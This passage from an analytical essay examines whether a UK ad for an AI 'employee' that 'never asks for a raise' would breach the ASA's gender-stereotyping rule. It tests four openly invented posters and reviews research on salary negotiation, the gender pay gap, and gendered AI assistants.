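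The ASA can judge only the ad, whatever the character. It explains in *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* that the Code does not apply to the products advertised and that the regulator cannot comment on what an AI product does. A complaint about an AI "employee" having a female voice would fall outside the Code if the voice did not appear in the product's advertising.

### Four invented ads

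The four posters discussed here are invented and do not reconstruct the Narwhal Labs campaign. Each appears at a British railway station and promotes an AI "employee" with the line "Never asks for a raise". Only the pictures and captions around the line differ.

#### Invented poster: the line with no character

This poster has the line, the product name and a company logo. A complainant could point out that the shelf seller broke the rule through wording, and that the ASA considers a stereotype from the perspective of the group concerned. A woman whose manager has called her pushy for asking for more money might well read the line as a remark about her. If she also pictures an uncomplaining assistant as female, the poster has evoked a stereotype even though it doesn't depict one.

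The advertiser can simply answer that the poster does not mention women. In the shelf and PeoplePerHour cases, the word "girl" or "girls" showed whose abilities were in question. Here the joke compares the software only with employees, who include men. Rule 4.9 covers stereotypes that an ad includes, and it would become almost limitless if it also covered every association a reader might bring. The case against a breach is much stronger. People who felt the poster insulted workers in general could still complain of offence under rule 4.1, but that would not be a complaint about sexism.

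#### Invented poster: the line with a woman

The complaint becomes far more plausible if a photograph of a smiling young woman at a desk appears above the line, with the caption "Your new AI employee". The advertiser has then given its imagined perfect worker a woman's face and praised it for not wanting more money. The ASA objected to similar praise in the EverAI ad. In 2022 it had also ruled against a Match.com video in which a woman listed the things that made her "a keeper". These included making her partner's protein shake and, as ITV's *TikTok post by dating site Match.com banned for perpetuating harmful gender stereotypes* (2022) reports, laying out a fresh towel and socks for his shower. HuffPost UK's *The Gender Stereotypes In This Dating Ad Are So Bad* quotes the ASA's reasoning that the video reinforced the idea that women should be "subservient to men" to keep a relationship.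 An office version of that idea would bear directly on women's progress at work, which the rule exists partly to protect.

A complainant could also read the joke as criticising real women who do ask for raises. CAP and BCAP advise against mocking people for not conforming to a gender stereotype, and the ASA has since said that it applied this principle to an ad that belittled a woman running a business. On either reading, the complaint depends on the ASA accepting that there is a recognised stereotype about women and pay, as it accepted one about women and technology.

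The advertiser would reply that the Code lets it feature one gender, and that a woman sitting at a desk is not a stereotype. She isn't serving anyone, the text does not call her a girl, and not asking for a raise is true of all software. The company could replace her with a man without changing the text. Mondelez failed with a similar argument about reversing the roles, but its ad opened with a mother and ended with a line about her, which connected the fathers' incompetence with their gender. On this poster, only the photograph connects the joke to women.

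Both sides have a reasonable case, and small changes to the campaign could decide the outcome. The complaint would be stronger if the poster said "She never asks for a raise" or showed a male boss looking on with approval. It would be weaker if the poster belonged to a series that showed men equally often as the same uncomplaining AI worker, as long as people were likely to see the other posters. Showing a man only as the satisfied customer would not help the advertiser, for the same reason that JML's male presenter did not help JML.

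#### Invented poster: the line with a man

A smiling man replaces the woman at the desk. Rule 4.9 also protects men, as the ruling against Mondelez showed, and CAP gives responsibility for financial security as an example of a role associated with men. If the man looked timid or foolish, a complainant could say that the poster mocked him for failing to stand up for himself as men are expected to.

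A different objection is that the poster makes competence look male. RPC's *Gender stereotyping and the use of one gender in an ad* (2020) describes a television ad for the computer retailer PCSpecialist that showed three men doing things such as coding and producing music. The ASA ruled against the ad because it implied that excellence in those fields was "the preserve of men" (quoted in Blake, *Advertising Standards bans UK PC retailer advert for perpetuating 'harmful gender stereotypes'*).

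Both objections are weak if the man simply looks cheerful, even though the words are identical to those on the poster with the woman. Nothing belittles him, and people don't especially associate contentment with one's salary with men, so the poster doesn't reinforce a male stereotype. One man at a desk also implies much less about who can do a job than three men presented as the leading figures in their fields. An advertiser might think the difference in treatment unfair. It follows from the rule's purpose, which is to stop ads from reinforcing particular beliefs about men and women, because the same joke can reinforce a belief about one sex but not the other.

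#### Invented poster: a woman beside a demanding male colleague

On the left of this poster, a red-faced man leans across a desk with his hand out, above the words "Wants a raise. Again." On the right, the smiling woman sits above "AI employee. Never asks for a raise." The complainant no longer has to argue that the photograph brings gender into the joke, because the poster contrasts a man who demands money with a woman who does not. CAP and BCAP name assertiveness as a stereotypically male characteristic and warn against direct contrasts of this kind. In the Volkswagen ruling, the ASA applied that warning to a much subtler ad. To a working woman, the poster could suggest that a good female colleague accepts what she is given. A man could also object, because it makes men look greedy.

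Of the four invented posters, this one gives a complainant the strongest case. The best defence is that it contrasts a human being with a computer program, as the captions make clear. The man looks ridiculous, so the poster hardly promotes assertiveness in men, and his red face might mark the scene as a cartoonish exaggeration, like the Foster's ad. But Volkswagen also argued that its ad was about something other than gender, and the ASA judged it by the contrast that viewers were likely to notice. Foster's could rely on characters whom listeners had known for years, and a new software company has no such characters.

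The advertiser could weaken that case by adding a woman on the left who also asks for a raise. Viewers would have less reason to associate asking for a raise with men and contentment with women. But the AI "employee" would still have a woman's face, so the poster would remain open to the objections that apply when she appears alone.

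## Why a joke about pay rises can be heard as a remark about women

The line "never asks for a raise" does not mention women. A critic could still argue that it is about them, in three steps:

1. People expect women not to ask for more pay.
2. Women who do ask pay a price for it, because others think less of them or turn them down.
3. An advertiser who praises a female worker for never asking presents her silence as a virtue, and so encourages the idea that real women should keep quiet too.

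This argument is open to critics of the Narwhal Labs campaign, but nothing in the known facts shows that any of them made it.

One could reply that the joke is about all employees, including men, because the same words would work in an ad for a photocopier.

Which reading fits depends mostly on whether the ad presented the "employee" as a woman, but also on the words around the line. Most readers would take it as a joke about staff in general if the next words were "never goes on strike", but "never takes maternity leave" would make it a joke about women even without a picture. It would also help to know what job the software was meant to do and whether the ad showed a human worker for comparison. The first two steps of the argument concern real women, so researchers can test them whatever the ad looked like.

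### The belief that women do not ask

Linda Babcock and Sara Laschever made the idea famous with their book *Women Don't Ask* (2003). The book had 2,109 citations by May 2023, the most of any work in a Google Scholar search for "gender" and "negotiation", according to *Now, Women Do Ask* (Kray, Kennedy and Lee, 2024).

Kray and colleagues also tested how widely people hold the belief and whether it is true. They asked adults from a nationally representative pool to estimate how often men and women negotiate, and gave them an incentive to be accurate. They then compared the estimates with what 1,435 students and 1,939 alumni of a leading American business school said about their own salary negotiations. Contrary to what people believed, the women reported negotiating more often than the men.

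The first step of the argument therefore looks sound, because it is a claim about what people expect, not about what women do. A false belief about women can still be a stereotype, and rule 4.9 depends on harm or offence rather than accuracy.

The belief may also do some harm. Kray and colleagues found that it increased gender stereotyping, even about traits unrelated to negotiating. People who held it were also more likely to see existing social arrangements as fair and less likely to support laws on equal pay. These last two findings are only associations, and people who already think the system is fair may simply find the belief convenient. The research also concerned a belief about negotiation, not an advertisement, and glancing at a joke on a poster may not change what a commuter believes.

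### Whether women ask less often

Most large surveys record what people earn but not whether they asked for more. *Do Women Ask?* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2018) used a 2013–14 survey that recorded both, for about 4,600 Australian employees in 840 workplaces. In the raw figures, 75% of men and 66% of women had asked for a raise since joining their employer.

Artz and colleagues then compared men and women within the same workplace and adjusted for differences such as age, education, occupation and length of service. Women were still 4.8 percentage points less likely to have asked, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers also adjusted for weekly working hours, the difference fell to 2.6 points and was no longer significant. Half of the women worked part-time, compared with 17% of the men, and men who worked short hours tended not to ask either. Among full-time staff the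 difference was only 1.5 points. They also found no significant difference in how often men and women asked for promotion.

Whether to adjust for hours depends on the question. Adjusting makes sense when testing whether being a woman in itself makes someone less likely to ask. But a critic of the ad may care about how working women fare in general, and many of them work part-time. The raw gap of nine points is still relevant to that concern.

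Artz and colleagues counted people as having asked for a raise unless they ticked a statement that they had not tried to get better pay, so the total may include some who received a raise without asking. The researchers also warn that they cannot rule out having missed a real difference, that people may misreport their own behaviour, and that Australia may not be typical.

The British evidence they cite is older and less precise. McGovern and colleagues analysed a survey called Working in Britain in 2007 and estimated that women asked for a raise less often than men by a fairly large margin, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result does not establish that British women asked less often, but it is also poor evidence that they asked as often as men.

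Laboratory research has given more support to the idea that women don't ask, but Kray and colleagues criticise its most cited experiment. Small and colleagues (2007) had an experimenter tell students that payment for a task could vary, then offer them the lowest amount in the range. Women negotiated less often than men. But the experimenter dealt with the students face to face and also judged whether they had negotiated, so could have influenced the result unintentionally. The effect in one of the studies was six times the average in a later review of such research. Kray and colleagues know of one attempt to repeat the experiment, which found no difference between men and women.

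Whether women negotiate can also depend on what they are told about pay. Artz and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Leibbrandt and List (2015) varied this information. When they told workers that wages were negotiable, men and women negotiated equally often. When they left this unclear, men were more likely to negotiate for higher pay, and women were more likely to signal that they would work for less. A woman who doesn't ask may therefore be unsure whether her employer allows it.

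Behaviour also seems to have changed over time. Kray and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies in which people reported whether they had started salary negotiations. Before the twenty-first century, men reported doing so more often, but the difference then disappeared and later reversed. Kray and colleagues' own figures come from graduates of one elite business school, who are hardly typical of office workers. Still, those figures and the Australian survey together make it hard to argue that women in general stay silent about pay.

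### What happens to women who ask

The Australian survey found a clearer difference in who obtained a raise. One in five men had negotiated one successfully, compared with 13% of women. After adjusting for hours and the other differences, Artz and colleagues found that women were four percentage points less likely to have succeeded. Given the 16% success rate across the whole sample, that made women about a quarter less likely to obtain a raise.

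That comparison covers all employees, including those who had never asked. A supplementary analysis covered only the 3,190 people the researchers counted as having asked, and among them women were 5.4 points less likely to have succeeded. So it is unlikely that women got fewer raises merely because fewer of them asked.

The difference was small and not statistically significant among employees under 41, but women over 40 were nearly eight points behind men. The survey cannot show whether younger women will face the same difficulty as they age or belong to a generation that employers treat more equally. Artz and colleagues also found no significant difference between men and women in the chance of getting a promotion.

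The argument's second step is that people think worse of a woman because she asked, which is not quite the same penalty as a refusal. The best-known evidence for it comes from laboratory experiments by Bowles, Babcock and Lai (2007). As Artz and colleagues summarise them, men penalised women who started salary negotiations, while women penalised both men and women who did. The experiments therefore support this step most directly when a man is judging the woman who asks. Bowles and colleagues attributed the results to how nice and how demanding the person seemed.

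Later experiments had mixed results. Artz and colleagues report that Amanatullah and Tinsley (2013) found that people liked women less when they negotiated assertively for themselves. Women who negotiated unassertively for somebody else risked seeming incompetent. Men faced neither problem. But in a study of how people judged leaders, Bongiorno, Bain and David (2014) found that people considered assertive women as likeable and influential as assertive men, and judged tentative women less favourably.

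Kray and colleagues point out that nobody has demonstrated that women stay silent to avoid a penalty. In the Australian survey, slightly more men than women (14.6% compared with 12.9%) said they had not asked because they were worried about their relationship with their manager. The second step requires only that women face some penalty for asking, whether or not it deters them. There is reasonable evidence that they do, although much of it comes from laboratory studies and it is weaker for younger women.

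### Whether the joke praises a woman's silence

The third step depends on the difference between what people think women do and what they think women should do. The joke only works if somebody does ask for raises. It becomes a remark about women if readers also feel that a woman who asks is being difficult, because the software then behaves as they would like real women to behave. If readers believed only that women never ask, a female AI worker who never asked would be no improvement on a real woman, and there would be no joke at women's expense.

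The research on penalties therefore matters more to the critics' case than the well-known claim that women don't ask for pay rises. Evidence that women now ask as often as men doesn't defeat that case. If anything, it strengthens it, because it means many women are among the people being mocked.

"Never asks for a raise" presents silence about pay as a selling point. The hard part for critics is showing that readers would connect that silence with women. Most of the men and most of the women in the Australian survey had asked for a raise, so a joke about people who ask applies to both. Unless the ad presented the worker as female, someone could accept all the research on penalties and still reasonably think the joke was about staff in general.

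An advertiser could also object that software loses nothing by not asking for a pay rise, whereas a woman who doesn't ask may go without money she has earned. On this view the line is funny because the comparison is absurd, and nobody would treat it as advice for people. But the advertiser chose the word "employee", which invites readers to compare the software with a person. Experiments on gendered AI address the separate question of whether people carry attitudes from female-looking software over to real women.

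### The UK gender pay gap

Critics could add that the joke touches on a real disadvantage, because women in the UK still earn less than men. The newest official figures are for April 2026, the month the ASA received the complaints. Over the preceding year, the gender pay gap fell from 13.0% to 12.3% among all employees and from 7.2% to 6.8% among full-time employees, according to *Low pay has stopped falling for the first time in 15 years*, an analysis published that October by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank. Ciphr, a payroll software company, analysed the same data and put median full-time pay at £21.51 an hour for men and £20.05 for women.

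The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the figures, calculates the gap as the difference between men's and women's median hourly pay, excluding overtime, as a percentage of men's. The figure compares men and women across all jobs, so it does not show that employers pay a woman 6.8% less than a man for the same work.

The gender pay gap is larger among all employees than among full-time employees because part-time jobs pay less per hour and women are more likely to do them. In April 2025, about 84% of male employees worked full-time, compared with about 60% of female employees. Among part-time employees, women earned slightly more per hour than men.

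Official figures may understate the gender pay gap. WiredGov's *Gender pay gap underestimated in official statistics* (2025) describes a study in which researchers at University College London and three other institutions argue that the data give too little weight to jobs in small, young private companies. The ONS told Euronews (2025) that it had recently made several improvements.

In 2025 the full-time gender pay gap was 0.9% for employees aged 22 to 29 and 12.5% for those in their fifties. The ONS suggests that the sharp increase around age 40 may result from motherhood. This age pattern resembles the Australian finding that women over 40 were less successful in negotiating raises, but neither set of figures shows that refused requests cause the pay gap.

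The gap is also wide among high earners. The Resolution Foundation reports that it grew from 14.9% in 2023 to 17.3% in 2026 for full-time employees at the 90th percentile, who earn more than 90% of the others. Kray and colleagues cite earlier American research in which women with business degrees earned 88% of what men with business degrees earned soon after graduating, but only 63% ten years later. If such women negotiate at least as often as men, as the business school data indicate, failing to ask is unlikely to be the main reason they earn less.

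The gender pay gap varies too much between office jobs to support a general claim. According to Ciphr, office managers had the widest full-time gap of any mainly female occupation in 2026, at 18.3%, up from 9.9% the year before. A jump of that size suggests that the estimate is not very reliable. Female personal assistants and secretaries who worked full-time earned 7% more than their male colleagues.

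The pay gap is therefore a reason to take a joke about women's pay seriously, but it does not help determine whether this joke was about women.

### Whose work the software might do

A joke about replacing staff could also fall more heavily on women if the staff in question are mostly women. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, examined this in a research brief called *Gen AI, occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work*, which the Manila Bulletin (2026) dates to 5 March 2026. The ILO's press release gives these figures for occupations in which one sex predominates:

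| | Mainly female occupations | Mainly male occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to generative AI | 29% | 16% |
| In the highest exposure categories | 16% | 3% |

Exposure is the degree to which generative AI could do the tasks in an occupation. The ILO sorts occupations into categories of exposure, and those in the highest categories have the greatest risk of automation. Occupations are at higher risk when their tasks are routine and easy to set out as rules, which is why the ILO singles out secretaries, receptionists, payroll clerks and accounting assistants. Construction and manual trades, where more men work, are harder to automate. The press release does not explain how the ILO scores each task or what score counts as exposed, so it is difficult to judge how much a different cut-off would change the percentages.

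The percentages in the table count occupations, not people, so the 29% figure does not mean that 29% of women have exposed jobs. An occupation with a million workers counts the same as one with a few thousand. 7news reports that the brief covered 436 occupations, of which 82 were mainly female. If the ILO based its percentage on all 82, about 24 of them were exposed.

In a separate figure that does count jobs, the ILO estimates that more than 40% of women's employment is exposed in several economies, including the UK. For comparison, it estimates that 41% of all jobs in high-income countries, including men's, are exposed. The press release gives no figure for British men, but it reports that women are more exposed than men in 88% of the countries analysed.

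None of this is a forecast of job losses. The ILO expects generative AI to affect the quality of jobs more widely than their number, for example by increasing workloads and monitoring or reducing people's control over their work. It also thinks the technology could improve working conditions if employers introduce it responsibly.

The strength of the reply "it's a joke about all staff" depends partly on the job. According to Ciphr's analysis, women make up about 66% of the UK's full-time administrative and clerical workers. If Narwhal Labs advertised its "employee" as a receptionist or an office administrator, many readers would picture a woman as the person who used to ask for the raise, even if the ad showed only a logo. If the company advertised it as a programmer, the picture would probably be different, since 83% of full-time programmers and software developers are men. If the "employee"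 did a bit of everything, readers would picture no one in particular.

Even so, a joke can affect a mostly female workforce without being about women. Most train drivers are men, but few people would call a joke about train drivers wanting more money a remark about men. A critic who calls the ad sexist would need to show that it used the association between women and the job, for instance by giving an AI receptionist a woman's name and praising her for being no trouble.

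## What giving an AI worker a gender does

An AI is gendered if its makers or sellers have given it a gender through a name, voice, face or pronoun. Any one of these is enough. The start-up Artisan, for example, called its AI sales agent "Ava". If Narwhal Labs did something similar, critics could object to the character's gender as well as to the joke about raises. People had already objected to gendered AI before the campaign.

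### The objection to obedient female assistants

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, raised the objection in 2019, when the most familiar AI helpers were voice assistants on phones and smart speakers. Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant had all launched with female-sounding voices, according to Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*. UNESCO worked on its report, *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), with the EQUALS Skills Coalition, a group of public and private bodies that encourages women and girls to learn digital skills. The title is the reply Siri used to give when a user called it a bitch. By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", but the coalition argued that the assistant was still just as submissive.

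UN News' *Are robots sexist?* quotes Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director of gender equality, on "obedient and obliging machines that pretend to be women". Corat argued that the machines' subservience influences how people speak to female voices and sets a model for how women respond to requests. The report also drew on the scholar Safiya Noble. According to TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN*, Noble thinks that barking commands such as "find" or "call" at a female voice teaches people, particularly children, that women should respond on demand.

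People still make this argument. UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) contrasts the female assistants with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a male-voiced system for doctors, and concludes that the message is "women serve and men instruct". Some of the facts behind the original complaint have changed, though. In July 2020, Brookings repeated a 2017 test of how the four assistants answered sexual harassment and found that their makers had rewritten the replies to be more clearly negative. Google had also started assigning its assistant's default voice at random.

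The objection claims both that people apply their stereotypes about women to female machines and that obedient female machines strengthen those stereotypes. If a manager is curt with a female-voiced assistant because he thinks of it as a secretary, that supports only the first claim. Evidence for the second would be that spending time with the assistant made him curter with his female colleagues, or made him expect more obedience from them. UNESCO's report makes both claims, but the coalition calls the report's discussion of voice assistants a "think piece", so the evidence has to come mainly from experiments.

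### Whether people apply stereotypes to machines

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University found that people responded to male-sounding and female-sounding computers in line with gender stereotypes. Later experiments with robots gave similar results. *Implications of AI Bias in HRI* (Hitron, Morag and Erel, 2023) describes one in which people credited a short-haired, masculine robot with more agency than a long-haired, feminine one. In another, people preferred healthcare and security robots whose gender matched the stereotype for the job.

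The robot research has produced mixed results. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of the field, lists 16 measures on which the effect of a robot's gender depended on the user's gender. People responded better to a robot of their own gender on eight of these measures, and to a robot of the opposite gender on the other eight.

#### A game about trust

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) ran the experiment most relevant to a compliant AI worker, reported in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*. They asked 402 people in the UK to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each scored 70 points, which the researchers converted into money. If both defected, each scored 30. A player who defected while the other cooperated scored 100 at the other's expense. Each player therefore had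 a reason to defect, although the two scored more in total if both cooperated.

Every participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner. For eight of the rounds, a label described the partner as a human or an AI bot and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The researchers told participants that the bots had learned the game and then had to identify in one of these four ways. In fact there were no partners, and a computer picked the moves at random. Participants also predicted each partner's move, so the researchers could tell whether someone defected to protect themselves from a partner they expected to defect or to exploit one they expected to cooperate.

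Participants cooperated with 55.0% of the AI partners labelled female and 40.3% of those labelled male. When they defected, exploitation was most often the reason if the partner was an AI labelled female. Both results follow from what participants expected. They thought female partners would probably cooperate, so more of them cooperated in return, and those who defected were often taking advantage of that. They thought male partners would probably defect, so they usually defected in self-defence.

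Bazazi and colleagues give percentages for human and AI partners combined, which readers can use to calculate how much of the difference comes from expectations.

| Partner's label | Expected the partner to cooperate | Cooperated | Exploited the partner | Exploited, among those expecting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 73% | 59% | 20% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 40% | 11% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 66% | 50% | 22% | 34% |
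| No gender | 61% | 49% | 19% | 31% |

Participants exploited female partners nearly twice as often as male ones. But when they expected a partner to cooperate, they were equally likely to exploit a woman or a man. The stereotype therefore seems to have affected whom they expected to cooperate, not their willingness to exploit that partner. Bazazi and colleagues also found that participants treated female, non-binary and ungendered partners much alike, but treated male partners differently.

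A critic of a female AI "employee" could still cite the finding that people expected software to be more accommodating because it was labelled "female". That expectation is close to the stereotype that a poster of a smiling woman who never asks for a raise might evoke. The experiment is less informative about how people treat such software at work. Each participant met each partner only once, so nobody could build up trust or retaliate. Seeing eight labels in quick succession may also have made participants think about gender more than they normally would.

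#### AI managers with pronouns and faces

In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), Han, Cui and Yasseri tested whether the way an AI manager displays its gender affects how people rate it. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,505 people in total. Participants worked together online to identify a robber in a picture puzzle. They were told that an AI manager then chose the best player, who received an extra £0.50, but the choice was random. Participants rated the manager before and after they learned the result.

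In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description that called the manager "she", "he" or "the manager". It portrayed the manager either as a confident problem-solver or as someone who struggled with complex problems and gave in when others disagreed. The manager's gender had no significant effect on ratings of its fairness, competence, leadership or trustworthiness, or on whether people wanted to work with it. The description of its ability did affect these responses, especially among people who had not won.

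The second experiment replaced the description with a face. To create the faces, the researchers asked 152 other people to choose repeatedly between distorted versions of one face, picking whichever looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman, and then averaged the choices. Among the 1,348 people in the main task, those who saw the manager's face as feminine rated it as more competent and trustworthy than those who saw it as masculine. The difference appeared mainly among people who had won the bonus.

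Han and colleagues had expected bias against female managers, so the direction of this result surprised them. The face's perceived gender explained less than 1% of the variation in trust and competence ratings, compared with about 6% to 7% for winning or losing. The text experiment was not large enough to reliably detect an effect that small, so the contrast between words and faces is less certain than it looks.

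Another weakness is that many participants did not see the manager's face as the gender the researchers intended. Han and colleagues therefore grouped participants by how feminine or masculine they thought the face was. Participants gave that rating at the end, when they already knew whether they had won, so a winner who felt warmly towards the manager might have rated the face as more feminine.

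An earlier experiment with a similar puzzle found nearly the opposite. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) told 556 Americans that their manager was a human or an AI, and female, male or of unspecified gender. Among people who did not win the bonus, ratings fell most steeply for female AI managers, and the differences between managers were significant among men. Winners rated male managers higher. The researchers stated the manager's gender and showed a picture to represent a human or an AI, whereas in the later study only the faces conveyed gender. That might explain the different results, but nobody has tested it.

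Both studies concern an AI that judges people, whereas an AI "employee" takes instructions from them. A woman's face could have a different effect on an AI in that role. If an ad only called its product "she", the text experiment would be a reason to doubt that the pronoun changed how capable buyers thought the product was, but it would not show whether the ad demeaned women.

#### Voices for sale

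A voice can convey more about an AI worker than a gender label can. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) played ten synthetic ElevenLabs voices to 120 listeners in the United States and Canada. Six voices came from categories such as "flirty" and "temptress", and four from categories such as "informative" and "presenter". Listeners picked three adjectives for each recording from a list of 36. They chose submissive and sexual words more often for the female voices, and dominant and positive words more often for the male ones.

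The script explained only part of this. When the flirtatious voices read a neutral passage instead of a flirtatious one, sexual words fell from 46% to 18% of the adjectives chosen for the male voices, but only from 57% to 36% for the female voices. Ross and colleagues suggest that breathiness and sighs kept the female figure high. The prompts for all three flirtatious female voices include the word "breathy".

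The listeners may therefore have been describing a stereotype built into the product rather than adding their own. The results show that two voices advertised in the same category can convey different amounts of power. But most of the voices were meant to be seductive, so the results do not show that people would find an ordinary female office assistant submissive.

These experiments support the claim that people apply gender stereotypes to machines, but only in some settings. A label changed whom people trusted in a game, while a pronoun made no detectable difference to how they judged a manager. Bias sometimes favoured the female machine. None of the researchers checked whether participants treated women differently afterwards.

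### Whether machines strengthen stereotypes about women

In the most direct test, *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping* (Song-Nichols and Young, 2020), 45 children aged six to eight watched a cartoon of about 90 seconds featuring three female robots. One group saw a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary, with interests such as baking and knitting. The other saw a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist, with interests such as fixing cars. Before and after the cartoon, the children answered questions such as whether only men, only women or both should be florists.

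The share of stereotyped answers rose from 46% to 52% among children who saw the traditional robots, and fell from 46% to 41% among those who saw the others. The changes still went in opposite directions when the researchers left out the jobs and activities each child had seen in the cartoon, so the children had apparently drawn a general lesson about men and women from the robots.

This supports UNESCO's concern, but with some large reservations. The researchers tested the children immediately, so the effect may have worn off by the next day. They also accept that any cartoon character with an obvious gender might have had the same effect. Both groups saw female robots, so the experiment shows that the robots' roles mattered, but not that a female robot does more harm than a male or genderless one. Six-year-olds are also still learning what adults do for a living, while the likely buyers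 of an AI "employee" already have firm ideas about it.

The children in the study watched a short, cheerful film about robots that they were told would soon be in homes and businesses, but they never used a robot. In this respect, the study is closer to an advertisement than most research on AI is.

How a female machine responds to rudeness may also matter. Hitron and colleagues describe a video study by Winkle and colleagues (2021) in which a male actor was abusive to a feminine robot that was encouraging women to work in robotics. Compared with when the robot gave a flat dismissal, boys showed less gender bias when it answered with a reasoned argument, and girls showed less when it hit back verbally. This fits UNESCO's complaint about Siri's coy reply, although the participants were again children watching a video.

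No published experiment appears to test whether giving orders to an obedient female AI changes how adults treat women. *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024) sets out a plan for one but contains no results. Participants would work with an agent acting as a personal assistant or a technical expert, and the experiment would then measure their attitudes and how they communicated with another person.

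The indirect evidence for adults comes from experiments with machines that had no gender. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) studied 4,171 Americans who played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as a bot or a human, then ten more with a real person. In the first of two experiments, the odds of cooperating with the real person were about half as high for people who had started with a bot. This suggests habits formed with software can carry over to people.

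The same experiment gives less support to the idea that an obedient machine makes people domineering. Participants whose first partner always cooperated, whatever they did, went on to cooperate more with the next person than those whose first partner had chosen at random. The effect did not depend on whether they thought the first partner was a bot. Cooperating in a game is not quite the same as taking orders, but if a machine's total compliance led people to take advantage of others, the experiment might have shown some sign of it.

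Other experiments show that a machine can spread stereotypes through what it does. Hitron and colleagues had 33 pairs of students, each a man and a woman, debate each other while a small robot with no human features moderated. The robot controlled their speaking time and chose the winner. Afterwards the students took a test that uses how quickly people associate words as a sign of stereotyping. Stereotyping was strongest when the robot had favoured the man, and it disappeared when the robot had favoured the woman. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that biased suggestions from a simulated AI also changed which traits adults chose to describe men and women.

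These results make UNESCO's concern plausible but do not prove it. A robot that cuts women off in a debate is treating real women unfairly in front of witnesses, which an assistant with a woman's name is not doing when it books meetings. The claim that obedient female AI teaches adults to expect obedience from women remains a reasonable hypothesis. However, the ASA's rulings on animated and AI-generated women show that it can act without waiting for proof.

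### Neutral, chosen or varied

Companies that want to avoid the problem can make an AI gender-neutral, let users choose its gender, or vary the gender across products or users, though each option has drawbacks.

#### Making the AI neutral

UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore a genderless machine voice, according to Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*. But people often assign a gender anyway. In *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) tested a deliberately ambiguous voice in an experiment with 343 people. Participants generally heard it as ambiguous, but their ratings varied widely, and many leaned towards one gender.

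Text does not remove the problem either. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 Americans chat with AI models instructed to seem anything from very masculine to very feminine. Participants rated the models instructed to be "neither masculine nor feminine" at an average of 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. Some based their ratings on the chatbot's knowledge of certain subjects. One participant rated a chatbot as slightly masculine, despite its "very feminine" instruction, because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of a husband or brother.

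The slight tendency to see a neutral chatbot as male would not trouble someone who objects to women being portrayed as submissive. But Fadaei and colleagues note earlier evidence that the chatbot's occupation can change this tendency, so many people might still see a neutral AI receptionist as a woman.

Gender-neutral design may also make customers less attached to a product. In *Hey Siri, I Love You*, Ashley Martin of Stanford and Malia Mason of Columbia University report five studies with 10,781 people and data that included Amazon reviews. They found that giving a technology a gender increased stereotyping but also made people more attached to it, because it seemed more human. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Martin says that people stereotype gendered objects "in very traditional ways". A company that wants customers to think of its software as a colleague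 therefore has a commercial reason to give it a gender, even if it doesn't intend to say anything about women.

#### Letting users choose

Letting people choose an AI worker's gender avoids a single default and may have some benefit. Han and colleagues cite research by Claudy and colleagues (2025) in which some users, particularly women in male-dominated fields, chose an AI whose gender went against the stereotype. But other customers can use the same menu to order a female secretary. In a workplace, the employer may make the choice instead of the staff who have to work with the AI.

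In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) describe designing an AI host for live events. The team had given it a male voice, and a colleague asked whether it could offer a female one. Brennan and Cheong objected that if two agents differ only in voice, users are choosing between them on gender alone. They suggested creating a second character with its own personality, but worried that designers might make the female character warmer and more deferential. They propose checking for this by changing only the gender in an agent's instructions and measuring whether its behaviour changes. Their account is a case study, so it doesn't show how common these risks are.

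Letting buyers choose a face also makes little difference to an advertisement. A buyer may be able to select any of six after signing up, but the poster has to show one or none. The ASA ruled against EverAI's ad even though users could customise the character.

#### Varying the gender

Google named its assistant's voices after colours such as red and orange and assigned them at random, so not every assistant sounds like a woman. An individual user may still hear only a female voice and would not know that a neighbour has a male one.

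A company could go further and put female characters in roles that people associate with men. The children who saw the robot scientist and truck driver gave fewer stereotyped answers. But *Robot's Gendering Trouble* found no evidence that female robots helped as role models for women learning computer science. Cui and Yasseri's results also suggest that people may judge a female AI in authority more harshly when it disappoints them.

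The simplest option for a company selling an AI "employee" that works through email or chat is to give it no gender, because the product doesn't need a face or a voice. The ad might be less memorable, but it would avoid using a woman to represent the worker who never asks for more money.

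## Selling AI as staff who ask for nothing

Before Narwhal Labs, other companies had sold software by pointing out what human workers want and software doesn't need. The best-documented example is Artisan, a San Francisco start-up that told businesses to "Stop Hiring Humans".

### The "Stop Hiring Humans" campaign

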